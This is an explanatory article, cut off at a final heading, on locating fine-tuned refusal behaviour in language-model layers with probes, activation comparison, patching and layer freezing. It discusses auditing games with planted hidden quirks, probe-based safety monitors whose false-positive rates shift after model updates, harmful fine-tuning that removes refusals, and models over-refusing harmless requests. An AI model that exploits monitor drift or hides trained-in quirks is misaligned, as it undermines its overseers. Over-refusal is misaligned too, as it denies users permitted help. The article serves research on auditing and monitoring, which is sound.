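# Locating Fine-Tuned Behaviour in the Layers of a Language Model with Probes

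## What fine-tuning changes and what it means to locate a behaviour

Fine-tuning is further training, done after a language model's initial training on a large body of text, to change how the model responds. It can turn a program that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions, keeps to a house style or refuses certain requests. The training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its computation. A large model has billions of weights spread over dozens of layers, and the training procedure doesn't record which adjustments produced which new behaviour, so researchers have to work that out afterwards. Many of them examine the model one layer at a time, mainly using probes, which are small classifiers that learn to predict some property from what a single layer has computed.

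Locating a fine-tuned behaviour involves comparing two models. The *original model* is the model before the fine-tuning under study, and the *tuned model* is the same model afterwards. The original model may already have been fine-tuned for another purpose. For example, if a company trains a finished assistant further on legal documents, the finished assistant is the original model.

### Layers and the residual stream

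Most language models today are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96). Each layer computes something from the vector it receives and adds the result to that vector.

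The running total at each token position is the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and layers pass information to one another only by reading from it and adding to it. Each layer adds to it twice, once from its attention heads and once from its feed-forward block, usually called the MLP (for multi-layer perceptron). In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, layer $\ell$ performs

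$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the residual stream as the layer receives it, and $h_\ell$ is the stream as the layer passes it on. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step, layer normalisation, which matters little for this picture.) Applying the rule from the bottom of the stack upwards gives

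$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big).$$

The residual stream at any depth is the tokens' starting vectors plus everything the layers have added so far. An *activation* is the set of numbers in the stream at one layer and one token position, for one input. Information that a layer adds stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it, which makes it harder to locate a behaviour at a particular layer.

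An attention head moves information between token positions by taking it from the stream at one position and adding it to the stream at another. Each layer has several heads running in parallel. An MLP works on every position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of intermediate values, applies a nonlinear function to them and projects the result back down. Researchers associate MLPs with recalling facts and with transforming information already present at a position. In "The capital of France is", to simplify a good deal, heads carry "France" to the last position and MLPs help to supply "Paris". Some heads work only because of what earlier heads have added to the stream. The best-known example is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it.

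After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks the next token based on these scores, appends it to the text and runs again. Information flows only from earlier positions to later ones. Laubrock (2026) points out in *Represented but misread* that when a prompt presents a text and then asks about it, information the model has computed about the text can reach the answer only through the positions after the text. In a chat model, those positions include markers the developer places around the user's message. A location inside a transformer therefore has two coordinates, a layer and a token position, and a finding about one position may not hold at the next.

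### How developers fine-tune

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. For each prompt $x$ with a desired answer $y$, training raises

$$\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

the log-probability that the model gives to each token of the answer, given the prompt and the answer so far. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used about 13,000 prompts for this step, with answers written by hired labellers.

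Preference training starts from comparisons between answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce answers with a high predicted reward, usually with a penalty for differing too much from the starting model.

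*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which uses the same kind of comparisons without a reward model or reinforcement learning. DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a fixed reference model, and gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly.

Developers usually combine these methods. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as the typical parts of a modern recipe. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 pipelines apply them in that order, and the last stage bases its rewards on automatic checks of whether an answer is right. In a study of only the DPO stage of such a pipeline, the original model is the one produced by supervised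 fine-tuning. A finding that fine-tuning changed the late layers is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which stage the comparison spans.

Full fine-tuning may adjust every weight. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adjusts far fewer. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, leave an original weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and train a small addition to it:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is much smaller than $d$ or $k$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this means training 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. $B$ starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the original when training begins. Adding $BA$ to $W_0$ after training gives a model of the same shape as the original, so researchers can compare the two layer by layer.

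LoRA also makes plain that the person who sets up the training decides where the weights may change at all. Hu and colleagues adapted only matrices in the attention heads and kept the MLPs fixed. But a restriction on the weights does not confine the effects. Write $F_k(h)$ for everything layer $k$ adds when it receives the stream $h$. For the same input, the contribution of layer $k$ to the gap between the two models is

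$$F_k^{\text{tuned}}(h_{k-1}^{\text{tuned}}) - F_k^{\text{orig}}(h_{k-1}^{\text{orig}}),$$

and adding and subtracting $F_k^{\text{orig}}(h_{k-1}^{\text{tuned}})$ splits it in two:

$$\big[F_k^{\text{tuned}}(h_{k-1}^{\text{tuned}}) - F_k^{\text{orig}}(h_{k-1}^{\text{tuned}})\big] + \big[F_k^{\text{orig}}(h_{k-1}^{\text{tuned}}) - F_k^{\text{orig}}(h_{k-1}^{\text{orig}})\big].$$

The left bracket is the effect of new weights in the layer itself, and the right bracket is the effect of the old weights acting on an input that earlier layers have altered. Suppose a developer applies LoRA only to layer 10 of a 32-layer model. The original and fine-tuned models are identical up to layer 9. At layer 10 only the left bracket contributes, and from layer 11 to layer 32 only the right one does, because those layers have their old weights. The activations can therefore differ at every layer from 10 upwards,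 although only layer 10 has new weights.

### A model that learns to refuse

For example, a developer might have an instruction-following model that complies with nearly any request, including one for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank passwords. The developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with short refusals, and on harmless requests paired with helpful answers so that it does not learn to refuse everything. The tuned model answers the email request with "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that."

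Refusing a request involves at least three steps. First, the activations must come to differ systematically between harmful and harmless requests, which is what "recognising harm" means in a network. Second, a later part of the network must turn that difference into a commitment to refuse. People call this step the model "deciding", which is shorthand for the activations reaching a state that settles that a refusal will follow. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) studies this step, specifically how much of the available information about harm affects the decision. Third, the model must write the refusal one token at a time, with a full pass through the layers for each token. The vector at the last position must give a high score to a token such as "I", then to "'m" on the next pass, and so on.

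The architecture does not force these steps into the same layer or token position. For this reason, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, examine both the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat markers. The timing can also differ between models. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, point out that an ordinary chat model must decide whether to refuse before its first response token, whereas a reasoning model first writes a long chain of thought and may decide partway through it.

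Failures at different steps in a model can produce the same output. Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, begin with the familiar case of a multilingual model that refuses a request in English but complies with the same request in a less widely used language. The model may not have registered the harm in the second language, or it may have registered the harm but failed to form a refusal. These faults need different repairs, but we cannot tell from the output which one occurred. Similarly, a model that refuses to explain how to kill a frozen process on a computer may have misread the request, or it may have read the request correctly and refused anyway.

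The usual way of measuring refusal does not help here because it covers only the last step. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) count an answer as a refusal if it contains a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI", and use a separate classifier to judge whether the text is harmful.

Fine-tuning could have changed any of the steps. Laubrock separates what a model represents from how it turns that representation into an answer, and discusses the "superficial alignment hypothesis", according to which a model learns nearly all it knows in its initial training and fine-tuning mostly teaches format and style. If that is right, the original model in the example could already distinguish a fraud request from a recipe request, and fine-tuning mainly connected that distinction to a new response. Otherwise, fine-tuning also had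 to teach the model some of the distinction. Much of the work on locating behaviour in effect tests which account is right for a particular behaviour.

### Four meanings of "where"

"Where in the model is the refusal?" sounds like one question. Researchers have used it for four, and each has its own method.

| What "where" means | The question for the refusing model | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Where one can read the behaviour | At which layers do the activations reveal that a request is harmful, or that a refusal is coming? | Probing: train a small classifier on the activations of one layer at a time |
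| Where the activations changed most | At which layers do the two models differ most on the same request? | Activation comparison: run both models on the same input and subtract |
| Where an intervention alters the behaviour | At which layers does tampering with the activations switch the refusal on or off? | Patching (overwriting an activation with one from another run), or removing a direction from the activations |
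| Where training must act | Which layers must be free to change for the model to learn the refusal, or to be kept from learning it? | Layer freezing: train some layers and hold the rest fixed |

The four questions can have different correct answers. In a hypothetical 32-layer model, a probe could detect harm from layer 9 onwards, the activations of the original and fine-tuned models could differ most at layer 31, patching at layer 16could remove the refusal, and a new training run limited to layers 10 to 14 could be enough to produce it.

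Belinkov (2021) stresses in *Probing Classifiers* that the probe and the model are trained separately, so a successful probe is evidence that the information is present but doesn't show whether the model uses it. Because information persists in the residual stream, a probe that succeeds at layer 20 may be detecting something that layer 9 added. If a probe does equally well on the original model, it has found something the refusal might rely on, but not what fine-tuning changed.

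Subtracting activations measures change directly, but it picks up every change. A model that has learned to refuse may also have become more formal or more brief, and subtraction does not separate these effects from the refusal. Differences can also build up through the stack, because later layers work on the output of earlier ones. The greatest difference may therefore appear many layers after the new weights first had an effect.

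Interventions supply causal evidence, which the other two kinds lack. If overwriting an activation removes the refusal, that activation helped cause the refusal in that run. The model may still have other routes to the same output. Barez and colleagues also caution that even correctly identifying a mechanism does not guarantee reliable control over the behaviour.

Freezing a layer during fine-tuning tests whether the model can learn a behaviour without changing that layer. Even if the model learns to refuse with layer 12 frozen, training might still have changed layer 12 to produce refusals had it been free to do so. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) makes a related distinction between finding the component responsible for a behaviour and finding the best component to modify in order to change it. The paper treats the common expectation that these are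 the same component as a hypothesis to test. The residual stream gives some reason for this caution, since changing an early layer can alter the output by altering what every later layer receives.

### Who needs to know

Which meaning matters depends on the job. An auditor receives a fine-tuned model and wants to know whether training gave it an undisclosed behaviour. Researchers practise this in "auditing games", in which one party fine-tunes a model to have a hidden quirk and another tries to find it. *AuditBench* (2026) contains 56 such models. An auditor who also has the original model can compare the two models' activations, and one who suspects a particular behaviour can train a probe for it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that the quirks in these games come from narrow fine-tuning, so a tool that finds them may do worse on behaviour that arose on its own.

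Monitoring a behaviour requires less than locating it, because the probe only has to read the information, and it hardly matters whether the model itself uses it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes went from diagnostic tools to safety monitors on running systems. Much of their appeal is that the model computes its activations anyway, and a small classifier on top of them takes much less compute than a second language model that reads all the output. But the next round of fine-tuning may shift the activations the monitor depends on.

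People who repair models face the hardest version of this problem. Training a model to follow instructions can reduce its performance on some tasks, which Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax", and a model trained to refuse may begin to refuse harmless requests too. To undo such side effects and keep the benefit, a developer has to know where in the model a change will take effect. Finding this out requires interventions or training, since a probe shows only what can be read from a layer. Engineers who let tokens skip layers to save computation, as Li and Harris (2026) do in *SafeDepth*, also need to know which layers a harmful request must pass through for the model to still refuse it.

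## How a layer-by-layer probe is built, scored and controlled

Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced layer-by-layer probing for image classifiers in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They trained linear probes to predict what an image showed. In the 50-layer network ResNet-50, the probes' error rate fell from 99% on the raw input to 31% at the deepest site, rising slightly only once along the way. According to Belinkov, language researchers had the same idea at about the same time.

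### From labels to a curve

To probe the refusing model from the earlier example, a researcher first needs a few hundred labelled prompts. The label can describe the input (the request is harmful) or the output (the model refused). A label on the input is safer for comparing two models. The original model complies with nearly everything, so there would be almost no refusals to train on, but a request for help with fraud is harmful whichever model receives it. In the tuned model, however, harm and refusal nearly always occur together, so a probe trained on harm may detect the upcoming refusal instead. The prompts should therefore include cases where only one is present, such as a harmless question about killing a frozen process to which the model responds with a refusal.

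The researcher then chooses which tokens to read, because each prompt yields one activation per token at each layer and an ordinary probe takes a single vector. The last token is a common choice because it can draw on the whole prompt. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, read the full stop at the end of a sentence, where earlier work had found the sentence's content. Researchers can also average over all tokens, or use an attention probe, which learns how much weight to give each token. In the notation of *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026), the attention probe's score is $\mathrm{softmax}(A\theta_q)^\top A\theta_v$, where the rows of $A$ are the activations at successive tokens, $\theta_q$ sets the weights and $\theta_v$ reads the property. These choices can give different curves for the same model,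 because averaging can dilute a signal that sits on one token and reading a single token can miss a signal elsewhere.

Next, the researcher runs every prompt through the model, saves the activations and fits one probe per layer. The usual choice is logistic regression:

$$p(y=1\mid h_\ell)=\sigma(w_\ell\cdot h_\ell+b_\ell).$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation at layer $\ell$, $y=1$ means "harmful", and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any score into a probability. The vector $w_\ell$ is a *direction* in activation space: moving an activation along it raises the score. Alain and Bengio point out that this fitting problem is convex, which means that training cannot get stuck in a false optimum. A simpler method subtracts the average harmless activation from the average harmful one,

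$$w_\ell=\mu^{+}_\ell-\mu^{-}_\ell,$$

and puts the threshold between the two averages. This method has no settings to tune, which may help when a probe has to work on a second model. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026), which carried probes across 30 pairs of models, found that difference-of-means probes transferred as well as logistic regression or better.

The test prompts must differ from the training prompts. A random split is too easy if the dataset contains ten rewordings of one request, because some will end up in both the training and test sets. A stricter test holds out whole topics and phrasings, for example by training on questions about fraud and weapons and testing on commands about drugs. A common score is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

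A probe can perform much worse on a dataset it wasn't trained on. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained harm probes on the XSTest prompt set and tested them on OR-Bench, which includes 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful. Across four base models (models with only their initial training), AUROC ranged from 0.67 to 0.84. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench.

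*Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes a typical procedure. The study fits its probes on 1,600 statements, 400 from each of four datasets, using the last token and only layers at least 40% of the way up the stack. It keeps a layer if the probe there reaches an AUROC of 0.95 on its training data, then checks the chosen layers on held-out data, since a high training score may only reflect overfitting. A claim that a property is "most readable at layer 14" needs the same caution. If 32 layers have noisy scores, the highest score is probably an overestimate, and which layer has it is partly luck. The researcher can choose the layer on one set of prompts, report its score on another, and repeat the procedure on different samples to see how far the peak moves.

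Plotting the test score against depth gives the probe curve. The layer where the curve first rises above chance, the layer where it levels off and the layer where it peaks may all be different. Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place*, summarise the whole curve by its centre of gravity,

$$\bar{E}=\frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, s_\ell}{\sum_\ell s_\ell},$$

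which is the average layer number, weighted by the score $s_\ell$ at each layer. A flat curve over layers 0 to 12 has its centre of gravity at 6 although no layer stands out, so this number means little without the plot.

### Where inside a layer to read

Most studies probe the residual stream after a layer has added its output, but Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, compared eight sites in each layer. These included the attention output, the MLP's intermediate values and the two normalisation steps, which rescale the stream before it enters the attention heads and the MLP. The language experiments covered nine models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and 24 text-classification tasks in 31 languages.

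The best combination of layer and site beat the usual baseline, the residual stream after the last layer, by 2.0 to 4.1 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model. Using one fixed site, the second normalisation step (just before the MLP) at 60% of the model's depth, gained 2.44 points on average, or 86% of what an exhaustive search could gain. Searching every layer but reading only the residual stream achieved only 39% of that gain. The best depth was around 70% in the Qwen3 models and near 50% in the other two families, so 60% is a compromise.

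The 60% rule is a reasonable starting point, but it is weaker evidence about where a particular behaviour sits. Odonnat and colleagues chose the site after seeing test results on the same nine models. They also averaged over all the tokens of a text, and their tasks mostly concerned properties such as topic and sentiment, so a refusal signal at a chat marker could peak elsewhere. Part of the advantage may come from scale alone. Normalisation adds no information to the stream, but the language probes used a fixed penalty on large weights and at most 100 fitting steps, so the size of the activations affects how well a probe fits.

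Fine-tuning may also change the best site to probe. When Odonnat and colleagues probed an image model on unfamiliar kinds of images, the middle layers gave the best accuracy before fine-tuning, but afterwards accuracy rose all the way to the last layers. If language models behave similarly, a probe at a site chosen on the original model could understate what can be read from the tuned one.

### Why a rising curve need not mean new information

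It is tempting to conclude from a rising curve that each layer adds knowledge about the property. Alain and Bengio explain why this is wrong. A layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so it cannot learn anything further about the input. If $X$ is the property, $Y$ the activations at one layer and $Z$ the activations at the next, the data-processing inequality of information theory gives

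$$I(X;Z)\le I(X;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Their illustration is a picture of a lion beside the same picture as a page of raw computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the picture would warn a person in time.

However, later layers can make a property easier to read. Suppose two numbers in the activation, $a$ and $b$, are each either 1 or −1, and the label is whether they are equal. The pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are positive, the other two pairs are negative, and no straight line separates the two groups. If an MLP then adds the product $ab$ to the stream, a linear probe can classify every pair correctly from that number alone. AUROC jumps from 0.5 to 1 at that layer, even though $a$ and $b$ already determined the label in earlier layers.

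In a transformer, information can also move between positions. The inequality applies to the activations at all positions together, but a probe usually reads only one. Chat prompts often end with the same marker token. Its starting vector is then the same for every prompt, unless the model adds position information at this stage, so a probe on it has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. The score rises once an attention head copies information from the user's words to the marker. A probe on the user's words might have found that information several layers earlier.

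Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Belinkov describes an argument for using the most complex probe available, because it gives the best estimate of how much information the activations contain. But if the probe sees all positions, the data-processing inequality implies that this information can only stay level or fall with depth, so a perfect probe would do at least as well on the input as on any later layer. A linear probe is more useful for locating a property because it measures how easy the property is to read. It can miss a property that the model stores in a nonlinear form, so some researchers also train a small nonlinear probe as a check. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared the two in one transformer layer and found little difference, with scores of 0.961 for the linear probe and 0.969 for the nonlinear one.

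### Frozen probes, retrained probes and the logit lens

A researcher can compare the original and tuned models with two kinds of probe. A *frozen probe* is trained on the original model's activations and applied unchanged to the tuned model's. A *retrained probe* is trained from scratch on the tuned model's activations. Using both on the same prompts, at the same layer and position, gives four possible outcomes. The table assumes that the probe worked on the original model.

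| Frozen probe | Retrained probe | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The property is still readable along the old direction |
| Fails | Succeeds | The property is still readable, but the direction or the threshold no longer fits |
| Fails | Fails | A linear probe can no longer read the property at this site, though it may be readable elsewhere or in nonlinear form |
| Succeeds | Fails | The retraining probably went wrong, for example because there were too few examples |

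*Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (Zhao, Dufter and colleagues, 2020) tested both designs on BERT, an early language model with 12 layers. The probes predicted a word's meaning class in context, such as whether "Apple" refers to an organisation or a food. Before fine-tuning, the probe at layer 11 had an F1 score of 0.835, on a scale where 1 is best and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. After BERT was fine-tuned to label parts of speech, the frozen probe scored 0.072 and the retrained probe scored 0.735. A researcher using only the frozen probe would have concluded that fine-tuning had erased the meaning classes, although most of that information was still readable.

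A change of coordinates is enough to cause such a failure. Suppose fine-tuning turns every activation $h$ into $h'=Ah+c$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix and $c$ a constant vector. Then

$$w\cdot h+b=w'\cdot h'+b',\qquad w'=(A^{-1})^\top w,\quad b'=b-w'\cdot c.$$

Retraining can find a linear probe that gives exactly the old scores in the new coordinates, but the frozen probe still uses $w$. If $A$ is a quarter turn, the label may no longer vary along $w$. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) shows that if two models with linear output layers always give the same outputs, a map of the same general kind as $A$ relates their last hidden activations. A frozen probe can therefore fail even though the model's behaviour is the same. Leask and Al Moubayed found that, in some cases, simple transformations partly explain why probes transfer poorly from base models to fine-tuned ones.

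A retrained probe has the opposite weakness. It can learn any feature that predicts the label, including one that fine-tuning has just created, so its success doesn't show that the old direction survived. Its score also isn't an upper limit for the frozen probe's score. Tsatsos divides the frozen probe's $d'$, a measure of how far apart a probe's scores put the two classes, by the retrained probe's $d'$. This ratio can exceed 1 when the test data differ from the training data. In one of Tsatsos's four model families, the base model's probe reached an AUROC of about 0.76 on the instruction-tuned model, compared with 0.735 for the probe retrained on that model.

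The *logit lens* needs no trained probe. It applies the model's own output layer to an activation from a middle layer, as if that layer were the last:

$$\text{scores}_\ell=W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell).$$

$W_U$ is the final matrix, which produces the token scores, and Norm is the model's last normalisation step. For the refusing model, a researcher could take the score of "I" (as in "I'm sorry") minus the score of "Sure" at the last prompt token, and plot this difference layer by layer for both models. The two curves separate at roughly the layer where the coming refusal becomes visible as a choice of word.

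The logit lens shows only what an activation contains in the output layer's coordinates, so a middle layer whose lens output looks like noise may still contain the property in another form. The lens also works better for refusal than for harmfulness, because recognising harm need not make any particular next word more likely. If fine-tuning changed the output layer, the two models' curves may separate for that reason alone, so the researcher should also apply the same output layer to both models' activations.

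### Ranking and thresholds

A frozen probe can keep ranking prompts correctly and still misclassify half of them. For example, a probe might give three harmful prompts scores of 2, 3 and 4 on the original model, and three benign prompts scores of −2, −1 and 0, where a score is the value of $w\cdot h+b$ before $\sigma$ turns it into a probability. A score threshold of 0.5 classifies all six correctly. If fine-tuning adds 3 to every score, the harmful prompts score 5, 6 and 7, and the benign ones 1, 2 and 3. Each harmful prompt still outranks each benign one, so AUROC stays at 1. But all six scores are now above 0.5, so the probe labels every prompt harmful and accuracy falls to 50%. Moving the threshold to 4 restores accuracy to 100%.

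Fine-tuning can produce this effect just by adding the same vector $c$ to every activation, which changes every score by $w\cdot c$. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, looked for it in 16 updates to public models. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts, then ran the same probe and threshold on the updated model. In the worst case, the share of benign prompts flagged (the false-positive rate) rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18 of their main comparisons.

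A moderate shift is enough to cause a change of that size. If benign scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations leaves the threshold 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and about 15% of benign prompts then exceed it. Real updates also change the spread of the scores. Using both the new mean and the new standard deviation, Shire and Kim accounted for the change in the false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in about 90% of 63 cases.

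Accuracy can drop severely after harmful fine-tuning. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained six refusing models on 100 harmful examples each and applied frozen harm probes to the tuned models. AUROC was at least 0.75 in all 72 tests, but accuracy at the old threshold was 60% or lower in 49 of them. AUROC measures how well the old direction still separates the classes, while threshold accuracy also depends on whether the scores have shifted. A study that reports only accuracy may therefore mistake a shift for a loss of information. Resetting the threshold on benign prompts run through the tuned model helps to tell the two apart. If accuracy recovers, the cause was a shift.

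### Controls

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests whether a successful probe has read a property from the activations or simply learned the task. The probes predicted parts of speech from ELMo, a language model from 2018. For the *control task*, each word was given a random part of speech that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed only by memorising each word's label. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The hidden layer mostly improved memorisation, which is a strong argument for linear probes.

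Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to build a control task for properties of whole sentences, and harmfulness is such a property. Shuffling the labels of unrelated prompts doesn't test much, because nothing the probe memorises will help on new prompts. When *Refit the Probe* shuffled labels across whole sequences, the control probes stayed at the baseline, as expected. A more demanding control ties random labels to something that training and test prompts share, such as topic or template.

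*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for token position. Its probes predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed, and patching succeeds more often at early positions than at late ones. One control gives all activations at the same position the same random label, so a probe can predict the labels only by recognising the position. Another shuffles the real labels within each position. The real probes beat this second control by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were using more than position.

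Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort it takes to read a property. Imagine a sender who has the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits a first small block of labels at full cost. Both sides train the same probe on that block and use its predictions to compress the next one, then retrain on everything sent so far, and so on. The total number of bits is

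$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2p_{\theta_i}(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid x_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}),$$

where $K$ is the number of possible labels, $x$ stands for the activations and $y$ for the labels, and $\theta_i$ is the probe trained on the first $t_i$ examples. If the property is easy to read, the probe predicts well after a few examples and the total is small. Voita and Titov applied this to ELMo with a probe that had two hidden layers.

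| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real labels | Accuracy, random labels | Length, real labels | Length, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on random labels than on real ones, so selectivity is negative, yet the real labels took far fewer bits to describe. Selectivity is highest at layer 2 (7.9 points, against 5.6 at layer 1), but description length is shortest at layer 1. Selectivity rises when words become harder to memorise, even if parts of speech are no easier to read. Description length is therefore the better guide to where a property is easiest to read, though the random labels are still a useful check on memorising.

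Differences in activation size between layers can also mislead. An older technique trains one probe on a weighted mix of all layers and uses the learned weights to judge where the information is. Fayyaz and colleagues showed that in XLNet, another early language model, the input-layer vectors are much smaller than later activations, so they get a large weight in the mix to compensate. An earlier study had concluded from such weights that XLNet relied heavily on its input layer. Training a separate probe for each layer avoids this problem, but the usual penalty on large weights still disadvantages layers with small activations, because their probes need larger weights. The standard remedy is to subtract each coordinate's mean and divide by its standard deviation, separately for each layer. With a frozen probe, the researcher should use the original model's means for both models, because the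 tuned model's means would hide a uniform shift.

A *bag-of-words* classifier uses only the number of times each word occurs in a prompt. If harmful prompts mention bombs and harmless ones mention recipes, it will do well without any language model. Lee and colleagues found that such a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.834 to 0.846 on their prompts, so a probe that scored 0.85 on them would have barely improved on word counts. Zhao and colleagues used a similar baseline, the average of the sentence's word vectors. BERT's layer 0 scored slightly below this baseline, and layer 11 scored 0.16 above it in F1. Plotting the baseline as a horizontal line on a graph of probe scores by layer shows the depth at which the model's use of context begins to help.

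A researcher should also run the same procedure on a model that never had the training. The most basic comparison is a model with random weights. In Alain and Bengio's handwritten-digit network, probe error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers before any training. For a fine-tuned behaviour, the more informative comparison is the same model before the relevant training. Lee and colleagues trained harm probes on three base models that had never learned to refuse, and got AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944. The versions trained as assistants scored 0.946 to 0.976. Most of the information about harm that the probes detected was therefore present before the models learned to refuse.

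## What probes find in fine-tuned models

Around 2020, researchers began probing fine-tuned transformers to find out whether training on a new task erased the information about language that a model had already learned. They studied BERT and closely related encoder models, which process a whole text at once and label it instead of continuing it. These models were small (the standard BERT has 12 layers and about 110 million parameters) and were not trained to hold a conversation or refuse a request. Researchers have since asked a similar question about chat models, namely whether fine-tuning erases the distinction between harmful and harmless requests.

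### Small encoder models

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, fine-tuned BERT on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, finding the answer to a question in a passage, and working out the grammatical links between words (parsing). They trained new probes on each tuned model for eight kinds of linguistic information, such as parts of speech. Most scores fell by 0.5 to 2 F1 points. Repeated fine-tuning runs differed by about 0.7 points, and a BERT with random weights scored 6 to 41 points below the original, so fine-tuning had removed very little of this information.

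A layer-by-layer comparison of activations before and after fine-tuning showed the most change in the top layers. After training on question answering, the tuned model stayed close to the original up to layer 7. The exception was parsing, where the two models diverged from layer 4 or 5 and probes for sentence structure improved from about the same depth. Merchant and colleagues suggest that parsing needs more layers because sentence structure is hierarchical. They also suggest that the top layers generally change most because the training signal weakens on its way down from the output. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, likewise found the largest weight changes mostly in the deeper layers of small language models tuned on human preferences.

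Fine-tuning can raise or lower a probe's accuracy. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. One probe was trained to detect sentences with two neighbouring words swapped. In layers 7 to 12 of BERT, the probe's accuracy rose by 4.7 percentage points after fine-tuning on grammaticality judgements and fell by 4.6 points after fine-tuning on the sentiment of film reviews. In the lower layers, it changed by about a point at most.

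Those figures come from probes on the first token, a special marker whose vector is the input to BERT's classifier. When Mosbach and colleagues averaged over all tokens instead, the gain shrank to 1.5 points and the loss to 3.2. Much of the apparent gain in grammatical knowledge may therefore have been information already present at other tokens, which fine-tuning gathered at the marker. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, found that fine-tuning pushed clusters of examples with different labels further apart but largely kept the clusters' arrangement.

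### Wrappers around an intact capability

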